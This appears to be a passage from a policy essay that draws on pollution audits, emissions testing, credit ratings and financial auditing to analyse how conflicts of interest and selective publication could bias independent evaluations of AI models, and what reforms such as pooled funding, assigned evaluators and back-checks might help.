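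The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to be penalised. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them. Better AI evaluations will probably have little effect on developers unless a bad result has consequences.

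### Car owners and lenient garages

Something similar happens in American vehicle emissions testing, which is useful evidence because Gujarat might be a special case, with unusually cheap audits and a board that barely read them. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, counted 27 states that license several private firms to run the tests and 11 that use state-run facilities. In the private systems, car owners choose where to have their cars tested.

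*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) reports that private garages testing car emissions in California failed too few cars, even though garages that test cars often repair them too and can profit from a failure. For comparison, state officials ran roadside tests that had no consequences for the driver. For similar vehicles, about 40% failed under the officials' standards and about 20% failed at private stations. However, newer cars tested at new-car dealers were no less likely to fail than in the officials' tests. Warranties covered the emissions repairs on these cars, so a failure cost the customer little and the dealer had no reason to be lenient.

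Hubbard also measured what strictness cost a station. Customers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month reduced a station's monthly inspection revenue by about $98 and its profit by about $47. Customers could not look up failure rates, because regulators had withheld the figures, but they still tended to avoid strict stations. Hubbard attributes this to customers' belief that stations differed a lot and their ability to switch easily.

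Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined whether competition makes this worse, using 28 million tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that each extra rival led a station to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

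The effect is small, and competition explains only part of the leniency. But the researchers found it only where stations had reason to compete for customers. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Stations with nearby rivals also did not pass more luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around. The effect was close to zero for cars from the 2001 model year onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate. These differences would be hard to explain if areas with more stations simply had better-maintained cars.

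New stations reacted to nearby rivals several times as strongly as established ones did. They had few regular customers and could not attract any with an introductory price, so leniency was one of their few ways to win customers.

Pierce and Snyder found bunching similar to Gujarat's in car emissions results, where the number of cars at each emissions level drops abruptly at the legal limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

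### When the client can go elsewhere

In both countries, the assessor knew that the party under test could take its business elsewhere next time. This creates pressure to be lenient even without bribes. Bennett and colleagues report that undercover operations rarely found individual American inspectors taking bribes, and that garages paid inspectors almost entirely by the hour. They also cite earlier research which found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage, so employing honest people may not be enough to prevent the problem.

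An inspector may also have more at stake than the assessment fee. A New York station earned between $11 and $27 for a test, while servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost its owner over $2,200 a year, and the station wanted to keep that work. Free access to models, such as METR receives, can likewise matter more to an AI evaluator than any fee.

### A small market with public reputations

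AI evaluation differs from both of these markets because there are few evaluators, their names appear on published reports, and many readers of those reports know the field. This should make evaluators more careful than an anonymous auditor in Surat. Duflo and colleagues expected concentrated markets to give auditors better incentives, since a firm with a valuable name has more to lose. They also speculated that Gujarat's larger auditors, mostly non-profit institutions they did not study, might care more about their reputations and have less reason to distort results to win business.

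Reputation had some value even among the small firms. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 auditors at control plants. Fifteen of them under-reported pollution on average, but the best were close to unbiased. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy seemed to earn 12% higher fees than those at the 25th, although with so few auditors this could be chance. Their clients also received 22% fewer costly penalties from the board. The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean plants hired accurate auditors to show the board that they were clean.

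That could happen only because the board could tell good auditors from bad ones, as its head told the researchers. It ran its own inspections, so it could check the audits against them. Readers of AI evaluations seldom have anything to check the results against, so an evaluator can keep a good reputation by writing careful, well-argued reports, even if its conclusions are wrong.

There are few evaluators, so a developer that dislikes METR's findings can't easily find another organisation with the same skills and standing. This makes METR a little like a garage with no rival nearby. But there are also few developers to study, so METR has far more to lose from a quarrel with one of them than a garage has from losing one driver. Developers can also often choose to have no outside evaluation, so a strict evaluator may lose its client even if it has no competitors. Gujarat's plants, by contrast,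 risked closure if they submitted nothing, and American drivers had to pass inspection to register their cars.

Competition among evaluators may also increase. Governments and customers are likely to want more evaluations than a few nonprofits can provide, and new firms will enter the market to sell them. More evaluators would bring more expertise, but would also make it easier for a developer to find a sympathetic one. If the New York results apply here, evaluations by new firms that need their first clients deserve the most caution.

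AI evaluators probably invent results much less often than Gujarat's auditors did. An evaluator that made up its results would risk exposure whenever someone else tested the same model, and many of its staff chose the work because they worry about the technology. Pressure from developers is more likely to affect which tests an evaluator runs and how strongly it words its conclusions. The bias should still favor the company being evaluated, but it would be a mistake to assume that AI evaluators miss or hide two-thirds of serious problems because Gujarat's auditors did.

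Duflo and colleagues noted that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without oversight. The best-known example is credit rating, where bond issuers pay a few famous agencies.

In Gujarat, auditors distorted readings most visibly around the legal pollution limit. A series of AI evaluations that put models just below a developer's capability threshold would deserve similar suspicion. This pattern would not prove distortion, because a developer might deliberately stop short of the threshold. As with the factories, someone would have to repeat the measurements to find out.

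### Could AI copy the Gujarat reforms?

Central payment would be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. Research grants funded the pool during the experiment, but the researchers recommended that the board charge the plants to fund a permanent one. The industry would still pay for its audits but would not control who received the money. Proposals for pooled funding of AI evaluation use the same idea. A pool changes little for evaluators that take no fees. They would need guaranteed access to models, so that a developer could not punish a bad report by withdrawing access.

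Random assignment is harder to apply to AI evaluation. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all do roughly the same work, whereas a specialist in pathogens can't take over an evaluation of hacking skills. Developers would also object to giving an unreleased model to an organisation whose security they had not examined. And an evaluator needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, because learning a client's books takes a lot of work, and longer assignments would make sense for AI evaluators too.

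The assignment doesn't have to be random, however, because the important change is that the developer no longer chooses. A regulator could pick from a list of qualified evaluators, although it might have favourites, which a lottery would prevent. Even with only two qualified evaluators, a lottery would stop the developer from always picking the more lenient one.

Back-checks might be easier for AI than for factories in one respect. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, but a developer can store the exact version of a model so that a second team can run the same test on it. In Gujarat, checking one audit in five cost about $180 per plant per year, roughly a fifth of the fee for an audit. Repeating a sample of AI evaluations should also cost much less than the original work if the first evaluator shares its tests.

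The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to adapt. The colleges and the auditors measured the same chemicals by the same standard procedures, so a large gap between their results usually meant that the auditor was wrong. Two good AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model is scheming without either making a mistake, because they use different methods. A bonus for matching a second evaluator's result would work for simple scores, such as how many tasks a model completed, but for judgements about risk it would reward evaluators for guessing what the second evaluator would say.

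The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors they checked. Something similar could happen in AI evaluation even without corruption, because in a small field where people know one another and may hope to work together, a second evaluator could be reluctant to embarrass the first.

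## Credit ratings: payment by issuers and competition for their business

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, for an extremely strong ability to pay, down to D, for a debt already in default. Most letters are divided into three notches, such as A+, A and A−. Moody's, the third large agency, uses slightly different letters.

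Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade. Many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to hold anything lower, and regulators let banks keep less capital against highly rated debt. A high rating therefore saves the borrower money, so the borrower wants one even if it is less accurate than investors would like.

A credit rating resembles an AI evaluation more closely than a pollution reading does. It is a judgement about future risk, and a few well-known organisations publish such ratings under their own names.

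### From charging investors to charging issuers

John Moody published the first letter ratings in 1909, in a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that when his grade was lower than a bond's price implied, investors began to demand a higher yield. Moody had used mostly public information, and no regulation depended on his grades, so investors must have valued his judgment itself.

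Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings, but a subscriber could pass them on to others who hadn't paid. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) cite the economist Lawrence White's observation that agencies switched to charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, just as cheap photocopying spread. Ratings then became free to read. In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or about $212,000 on a $500 million bond.

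S&P began charging issuers for ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this gap to measure the effect of the change by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Healthier company finances can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings, since they would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well.

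S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. This increase saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

S&P may have raised its ratings because it learned reassuring facts about its new clients, since agencies consider a company's private information only if it pays them, though it is hard to see why those facts would have been concentrated where fees were high. The study compares the two agencies' ratings with each other, not with later defaults, so S&P may have been too strict before 1974 rather than too lenient afterwards. Either way, the change was small compared with the misreporting in Gujarat, where auditors hid most violations.

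### Two kinds of competitor

Fitch was a minor agency until the 1990s. In the median industry it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether competition improved the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave.

Competition seemed to make ratings worse. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch's share grew, although the effect on individual bonds was small. A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) raised the ratings of about one bond in 17 by a notch. Ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's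 share was large. These ratios come from one version of the analysis and can swing widely because few companies default.

Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several possibilities and found that Fitch's share did not follow industry profits or demand for debt. Company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries were no harder to judge. The bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from its rivals, which would have made the effect look smaller.

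The finding is still in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The claim that competition inflates ordinary corporate ratings is therefore too uncertain to rely on heavily, but this evidence also offers little support for the common view that competition makes assessors more careful.

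The Egan-Jones Rating Company competed with S&P but charged investors instead of issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings improved. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2014), a professional body for investment analysts, they became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk. Investors also began to react more strongly to S&P's downgrades than to its upgrades.

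Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that investors were already worried about, and S&P might have watched those more closely anyway. Still, the contrast with Fitch makes sense. Fitch competed with S&P for the same customers and could win them with generous ratings. Egan-Jones had no issuers to please, and its early warnings could make S&P look slow.

### Complex debt

The ratings that failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 were mostly for structured debt. A bank pools thousands of mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the payments in slices called tranches. If borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after those below it have lost everything, so a pool of risky loans can produce some very safe debt. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) often repeats the process with tranches from earlier pools.

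A rating agency's main decision is how much of the pool can be rated AAA. More AAA debt makes the deal more profitable for the bank. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home mortgages and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare how much AAA debt the agency's own model allowed with how much the agency approved. The agency approved more than the model allowed in 84% of cases, by an average of 12.1% of the deal. The deals that did worst in the model got the largest increases. For the lowest fifth, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be AAA, and the agency approved 69.4%. For the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero.

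The agency's adjustments to its model's results do not appear to have been justified by information that the model left out. Griffin and Tang could not explain them by the manager's experience or by extra protection such as insurance, and deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades later. The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Only 1.4% of the tranches it rated AAA before April 2007 met its published AAA standard for default risk, and most of the rest met the standard for AA. Given both the adjustments and the looser standard, debt rated AAA should on average have been rated BBB.

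Banks could also run the agencies' rating software themselves, free of charge, before asking for a rating, and redesign a deal until it just passed. An AI developer that has an evaluator's tests in advance can adjust a model in much the same way.

*Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) examined whether agencies favoured their best clients. The researchers studied 672 deals, mostly European, issued between 1999 and 2011. They converted each agency's ratings of a deal into the interest premium that investors would normally demand for such ratings, and compared this premium with how much business the issuer gave that agency that year. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch. Because issuers divide their business unevenly among agencies, the researchers could allow for differences between issuers, such as skill in putting deals together, as well as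 for the quality of the loans.

When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the premium implied by the agency's ratings was lower by 41% of the average. If the average deal's ratings implied a premium of 1 percentage point, the ratings on such an issuer's deal would imply about 0.59 percentage points. All three agencies favoured issuers that gave them more business, and they did so more strongly on deals with many tranches and during the boom of 2004–2006.

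Causation could run the other way, with issuers giving more business to agencies that had already rated them generously. Investors would still have reason to worry, because the generous agencies would end up rating more of the market.

### How honest raters can produce a biased rating

Ratings can be biased even if every agency is honest. For structured debt, an issuer could usually see an agency's proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and paid little or nothing if it declined. It could therefore ask several agencies and publish only the highest rating, a practice called ratings shopping.

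Suppose a product deserves an A, and each agency is equally likely to rate it one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high, independently of the others. A single agency's ratings are right on average. But if the issuer consults three agencies and publishes the highest rating, that rating will be too high 19 times in 27, since only one agency has to rate the product too high, and too low only once in 27, when all three rate it too low.

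| Agencies consulted | Chance that the published rating is too high | Average error of the published rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | none |
| 2 | 56% | 0.44 notches too high |
| 3 | 70% | 0.67 notches too high |
| 5 | 87% | 0.86 notches too high |

No agency has lied or been careless, and an investigator who read all their files would find nothing wrong. The bias comes from the issuer choosing the best rating, so consulting more agencies misleads investors who see only that one. If the issuer had to publish all three ratings, investors could average them and would usually get closer to the truth than with one.

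An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract two-thirds of a notch from the rating, but investors usually didn't know how many it had consulted. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, said in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market could not tell which agencies had looked at a deal but not been hired.

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why a practice possible since the 1970s did so much damage only in the 2000s. In an article for CEPR, they argue that the damage came when the products being rated became more complex. Agencies give nearly identical ratings to a simple bond, so its issuer gains nothing by shopping for the best one and has reason to publish them all, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Agencies disagree more about a complex product,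 and once they disagree enough, the issuer gains by hiding the lower ratings.

In the example above, if each agency can be wrong by three notches instead of one, the average error with three agencies rises from two-thirds of a notch to two notches. A product that deserves AA−, three notches below the top, then gets a AAA 70% of the time, which could never happen when errors were limited to one notch. Skreta and Veldkamp add that an issuer may make a product more complicated than it needs to be to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

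*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that agencies are honest. In its model, an agency can knowingly call a bad investment good, but loses reputation if the investment later defaults. Some investors recognize this, while others take ratings at face value. Under a wide range of conditions, investors as a group do worse with two agencies than with one, because the second agency's information helps them less than the issuer's extra chance of finding a good rating hurts them. The model also predicts that ratings will be more inflated in booms, when defaults are rare, and for clients who bring a lot of business, as Efing and Hau found.

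In 2008 the three large agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay in advance, whatever the result. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, but the issuer can still hide ratings it dislikes. They would therefore also require every requested rating to be published. They warn that an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work hard, so someone would have to oversee its methods too.

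It is unclear how much of the damage came from shopping. If issuers were hiding bad ratings, debt with only one published rating should have done worse than debt with two. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that, in a group of CDOs, tranches rated by only one agency were indeed more likely to be downgraded. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang) found the opposite for AAA tranches, where those rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang think that agencies loosened their standards to match each other. The upward adjustments that Griffin and Tang found also suggest that the agencies themselves were partly responsible. Shopping and looser standards probably both contributed, and their effects would be hard to separate, since an agency that fears losing a deal to a rival has a reason to loosen its standards before the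 issuer starts shopping.

### Why reputation protected ordinary bonds better

Agencies have long replied that inaccurate ratings would lose them business, because nobody would pay for ratings that investors didn't believe. Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, said in 1995 that its track record was "our bread and butter".

This defence holds up fairly well for ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn, who are critical of the agencies' incentives, cite research by Covitz and Harrison (2003) on Moody's and S&P as strong evidence that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest. The effect that Jiang and colleagues measured was also modest. Ratings of structured debt have a much worse record. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010, in which structured products defaulted far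 more often than other debt with the same rating. Structured products were also Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008. For the worst years, 2005 to 2007, Bae, Driss and Roberts quote White's finding that 90% of the CDO tranches issued with a AAA rating had lost it by June 2009.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers, pointing out that even in these markets, debt with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is true but is a weak test of the ratings, because an agency can rank every product correctly and still grade all of them much too high. An investor who bought AAA debt because it was supposed to be nearly free of risk was relying on the grade.

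Bad incentives did not cause all of these failures. The agencies had little history for the new products, and they underestimated how many mortgages would default at the same time. Skreta and Veldkamp object that honest mistakes should make some ratings too high and others too low, but that holds only if the agencies make different mistakes, and here they probably made the same one. The evidence from inside the rating process is therefore better evidence of bad incentives than the number of downgrades, since a mistaken model can't explain why an agency kept overruling it in the issuer's favour.

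As in Gujarat, reputation restrains an assessor only when the chance that someone exposes a false report, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the business the assessor would lose by reporting honestly. Corporate bonds and structured debt differ in both the expected loss and the business at stake.

An agency loses little revenue when one corporate client leaves, because thousands of companies issue bonds. S&P and Moody's also rate essentially every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to buy it. In structured debt, by contrast, a few banks arranged most of the deals, and an agency that offended one of them could lose dozens. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample examined by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which 12 firms had arranged 80% of the deals backed by subprime mortgages.

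Wrong ratings of structured products were also less likely to be exposed. Public companies publish accounts, so any analyst can challenge their ratings. The issuer of a structured product held most of the information about it, and could prevent an unrequested rating by withholding that information. During the boom, rising house prices also delayed the defaults that would have shown which ratings were wrong, and the agencies collected several years of fees before those defaults came.

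### The trouble with investor-paid ratings

Going back to investor-paid ratings might not solve the problem. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with the three large agencies on corporate bonds. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or worse. But a study cited by Efing and Hau found that another investor-paid agency, Rapid Ratings, was quicker and more accurate than Moody's. Which agency does the rating seems to matter at least as much as who pays for it.

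Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. An insurer that must hold highly rated bonds, but also wants a good return, would like high-yield bonds to be rated highly. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suggests that it was serving such customers. Regulations are partly to blame, because when they use ratings to limit what an investor may buy, the buyer and the seller can both prefer a generous rating. If insurers or governments come to require a favourable AI evaluation, companies that use AI may likewise care more about getting a favourable result than about what the evaluator found.

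Caixin's *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that leading Chinese agencies were considering making basic reports free and charging investors for detailed ones. In early 2025, over 90% of Chinese bond issuers had a rating of AA or higher, so investors could learn very little from a high rating.

### The American plan for a public board

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to take the choice of rater away from issuers of structured debt. The amendment, by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, would have created a board under the SEC, with a majority of investors, to choose which agency gave each new product its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or rotation and could have considered agencies' past accuracy. Issuers would still have paid for the rating and could have bought others.

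This was close to the Gujarat reform, with a board in place of the researchers. It would have stopped agencies from winning the first rating by being generous, and issuers from hiding that rating behind a better one. But rewarding accuracy would have been difficult, since it can take ten years to learn whether a bond's rating was right. Critics also feared that investors would treat a rating from an officially assigned agency as a government guarantee, and that agencies sure of a share of the work would stop trying to improve.

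Congress left the board out of the final Dodd-Frank Act and told the SEC to study the idea first, then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it did not create the board. The plan had passed the Senate easily soon after the crisis, then lost momentum during a study that took more than two years. So there has been no large test of assigned ratings, and the best evidence for the idea still comes from a few hundred Indian factories.

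### Developers choosing evaluators and results

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the lesson of credit ratings to AI, warning that developers who choose and pay their own evaluators will favour lenient ones. It proposes that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund.

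The proposal covers both payment and the choice of evaluator. Its account of the crisis, in which a bank refused a AAA rating by one agency went to another, is too simple, because there is evidence that agencies also bent their own standards. But the proposal would also prohibit developers from suppressing concerns found in an evaluation, which the ratings research suggests is essential. Skreta and Veldkamp warn that agencies' conflicts of interest and issuers' shopping for ratings can each produce bias alone, so a reform that removes only one may achieve little.

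Evaluating AI is more like rating structured debt than rating corporate bonds, because a few large developers hold most of the information, good evaluators can disagree, and it takes a long time to learn who was right. This is a reason to be cautious about the argument that an evaluator would never risk its reputation. Even where that is true, the evaluator's reputation doesn't stop a developer from leaving the evaluator's report unpublished.

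Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and three honest evaluators, working independently, each have a 60% chance of finding it. If the developer publishes all three reports, readers have about a 94% chance of learning of the danger. If it publishes only the most reassuring one, they learn of the danger only when all three evaluators find it, which happens about 22% of the time. Readers would be much better off with a single evaluator whose report was always published, because they would then have a 60% chance of learning of the danger. A developer that advertises its use of several evaluators therefore gives readers no reason for confidence unless they know it published all the results.

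The same arithmetic applies to a developer's self-assessment. A company can run a test with several prompts, sets of tools and scoring rules, and report the most reassuring result. Each run may be sound on its own. This is probably a bigger problem in system cards than shopping among outside evaluators, because a developer can do it in private and at little cost, and there are still few outside evaluators.

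A developer can rule out this suspicion by naming its evaluators before they start and committing to publish what they find. Evaluators can help by insisting on the right to say publicly that they examined a model, even if the details must stay secret. Then readers would at least know how many reports to expect.

Evaluators can also work uninvited, as S&P and Moody's do when they rate bonds whose issuers haven't paid for a rating. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, which limits what a developer gains by hiding a bad report. Uninvited testing works less well for the most serious questions, because outsiders can't test a model that the developer uses only internally and usually can't see a released model's full chain of thought.

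If the evidence on Fitch and Egan-Jones is right, a new evaluator's customers matter more than the competition it adds. Another evaluator that depends on developers for work may make the others more lenient. One that works for insurers, governments or companies that buy AI would have less reason to please developers, and might make existing evaluators more careful even if its tests were no better than theirs.

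## Financial auditing: consulting fees and dependence on large clients

Gujarat's auditors and the credit rating agencies depended on clients for their assessment fees. Large accounting firms had a further reason to please clients, because they also sold consulting to many of the companies they audited. An AI evaluator could end up in the same position if it advised a developer on a safeguard and later tested it. Accounting researchers have studied for decades whether selling consulting makes auditors lenient, and their findings are less clear than the scandals suggest.

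### What an audit certifies

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether those accounts fairly present the company's finances under the accounting rules. The auditor does not certify that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying. The opinion covers only material errors, those large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. American auditors must also judge whether there is substantial doubt that the company can survive another year and, if there is, add a going-concern warning.

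Auditors offer "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material errors, which means high confidence but not certainty. They can't check every transaction at a large company, so they examine samples, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and test the company's controls. Auditing standards don't assign a probability to "reasonable assurance".

Audits are weak at catching deliberate fraud because, unlike honest mistakes, it is concealed. A dishonest manager can forge an invoice and persuade a supplier to confirm it. Auditors also get much of their evidence from the managers who would be committing the fraud. A clean audit opinion is therefore good evidence against careless errors in a company's accounts, but much weaker evidence against fraud.

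AI evaluations currently offer less assurance than financial audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where assessors rely more on what the company tells them than they would at higher levels. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

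### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which about $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

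Some of the consulting concerned transactions that Andersen then had to audit. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran private funds called LJM that did business with Enron. Enron used one of them to set up the Raptors, complex structures that were meant to hedge its investments but put its own shares at risk. Andersen earned $5.7 million for advice on LJM and a similar entity, and about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors. An Andersen auditor who objected to these structures would have been criticizing colleagues' advice as well as upsetting the client.

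In October 2001, Enron disclosed that correcting the accounts for the Raptors would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Andersen had recommended the original accounting method and later decided that it broke the rules.

Enron's directors saw Andersen's double role as an advantage. They called it an "integrated audit", and Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee, thought it helped Enron that Andersen was involved in designing complex deals from the start. They had a point, since an adviser who knows a company well should be better at finding its problems. Andersen's staff raised many concerns among themselves, but the directors said that Andersen never passed these on to them. The detection probability, *d*, was reasonably high, but the reporting probability, *r*, was low.

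At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and decided that Andersen could manage the risks and should keep the client, Fox News (2015) reported. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later denied that the fees had made his firm less vigilant, according to CFO magazine.

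A senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. Jaedicke said no and added, "They would not last very long if they did that."

Andersen's audits of Enron might have failed even without the consulting fees, because Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose. A single case also can't show how often consulting work compromises audits, so researchers have to compare many companies.

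### What Congress banned

Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. It barred accounting firms from selling the following services to a company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems
- valuations and actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and human resources work
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal work and expert services unrelated to the audit.

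A new oversight board could add to the list or grant exemptions. Auditors may still sell tax advice and other unlisted services if the client's audit committee approves them in advance and the client tells its investors. They may also sell any of the listed services to companies they don't audit.

The bans help keep auditors from checking their own firm's work, such as books it kept or an accounting system it designed for the client. They do less to free auditors from dependence on the client, because the client still pays for the audit, and a large enough audit fee gives an auditor much the same motive to be lenient as a consulting contract does.

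### Consulting fees and managed profits

Researchers could not study consulting fees properly until companies disclosed them. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* required most public companies to do so from February 2001. The accounting researchers Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson collected the first disclosures from 3,074 companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that more than 95% of companies bought other services from their auditors, while regulators had believed that just over a quarter did. These services made up about half of the average company's bill from its auditor.

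Frankel, Johnson and Nelson then looked for signs that managers had adjusted their profits. Companies that paid high consulting fees were less likely to fall a penny a share short of analysts' forecasts, and more likely to match or beat them by a penny. A typical company's chance of matching or just beating the forecast was 8% higher in the quarter of companies where consulting made up the largest share of fees than in the quarter where it made up the smallest. As with Gujarat's pollution readings, a cluster of results that only just meet a target or limit suggests that someone has adjusted them.

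The study's other main measure was discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its business brought in. If a company reports a profit of $100 million but took in only $70 million in cash because some customers have yet to pay, its accruals are $30 million. If a model of similar companies predicts accruals of $22 million, the remaining $8 million counts as discretionary and may reflect managers' optimistic estimates. Companies that bought more consulting had larger discretionary accruals.

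However, fast growth or an unusual year can also make a company depart from the model, and such a company may well need more consultants. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, challenged the result on similar grounds. They adjusted expected accruals for each company's financial performance and found no systematic evidence that consulting fees compromised auditors.

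There are other reasons for doubt. Frankel and his co-authors found that companies paying higher *audit* fees showed fewer signs of managed profits. If money alone bought leniency, audit fees should buy it too. Consulting's share of the bill is also a poor measure of how much income an auditor would lose if the client left. Enron's share was about 52%, close to the sample average, but its total bill was $52 million. A small company could have the same share and matter little to its auditor.

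The bans provided another test, because they forced some companies to sharply cut their purchases of nonaudit services. *Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management in the Pre-SOX and Post-SOX Eras* found that companies that later made larger cuts had larger profit-reducing discretionary accruals before the Act, but not larger profit-increasing ones. This is not what one would expect if auditors were letting clients inflate their profits. But managers sometimes understate profits in a good year so that they can report more in a bad one, so auditors may still have been too lenient.

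### Bankruptcy warnings and corrected accounts

Going-concern warnings are a more direct test, because the auditor decides whether to issue one and the client usually doesn't want it. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between these warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or the two combined. They thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighed what they could gain from being lenient.

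A missing warning isn't necessarily a mistake, since many struggling companies survive. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* avoids this problem by studying only companies that went bankrupt, 203 of them between 2002 and 2013. It also found no significant relation between fees and warnings. But in Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors who earned larger fees for other services issued fewer warnings. These auditors may have been lenient, or they may have known their clients better and raised fewer false alarms.

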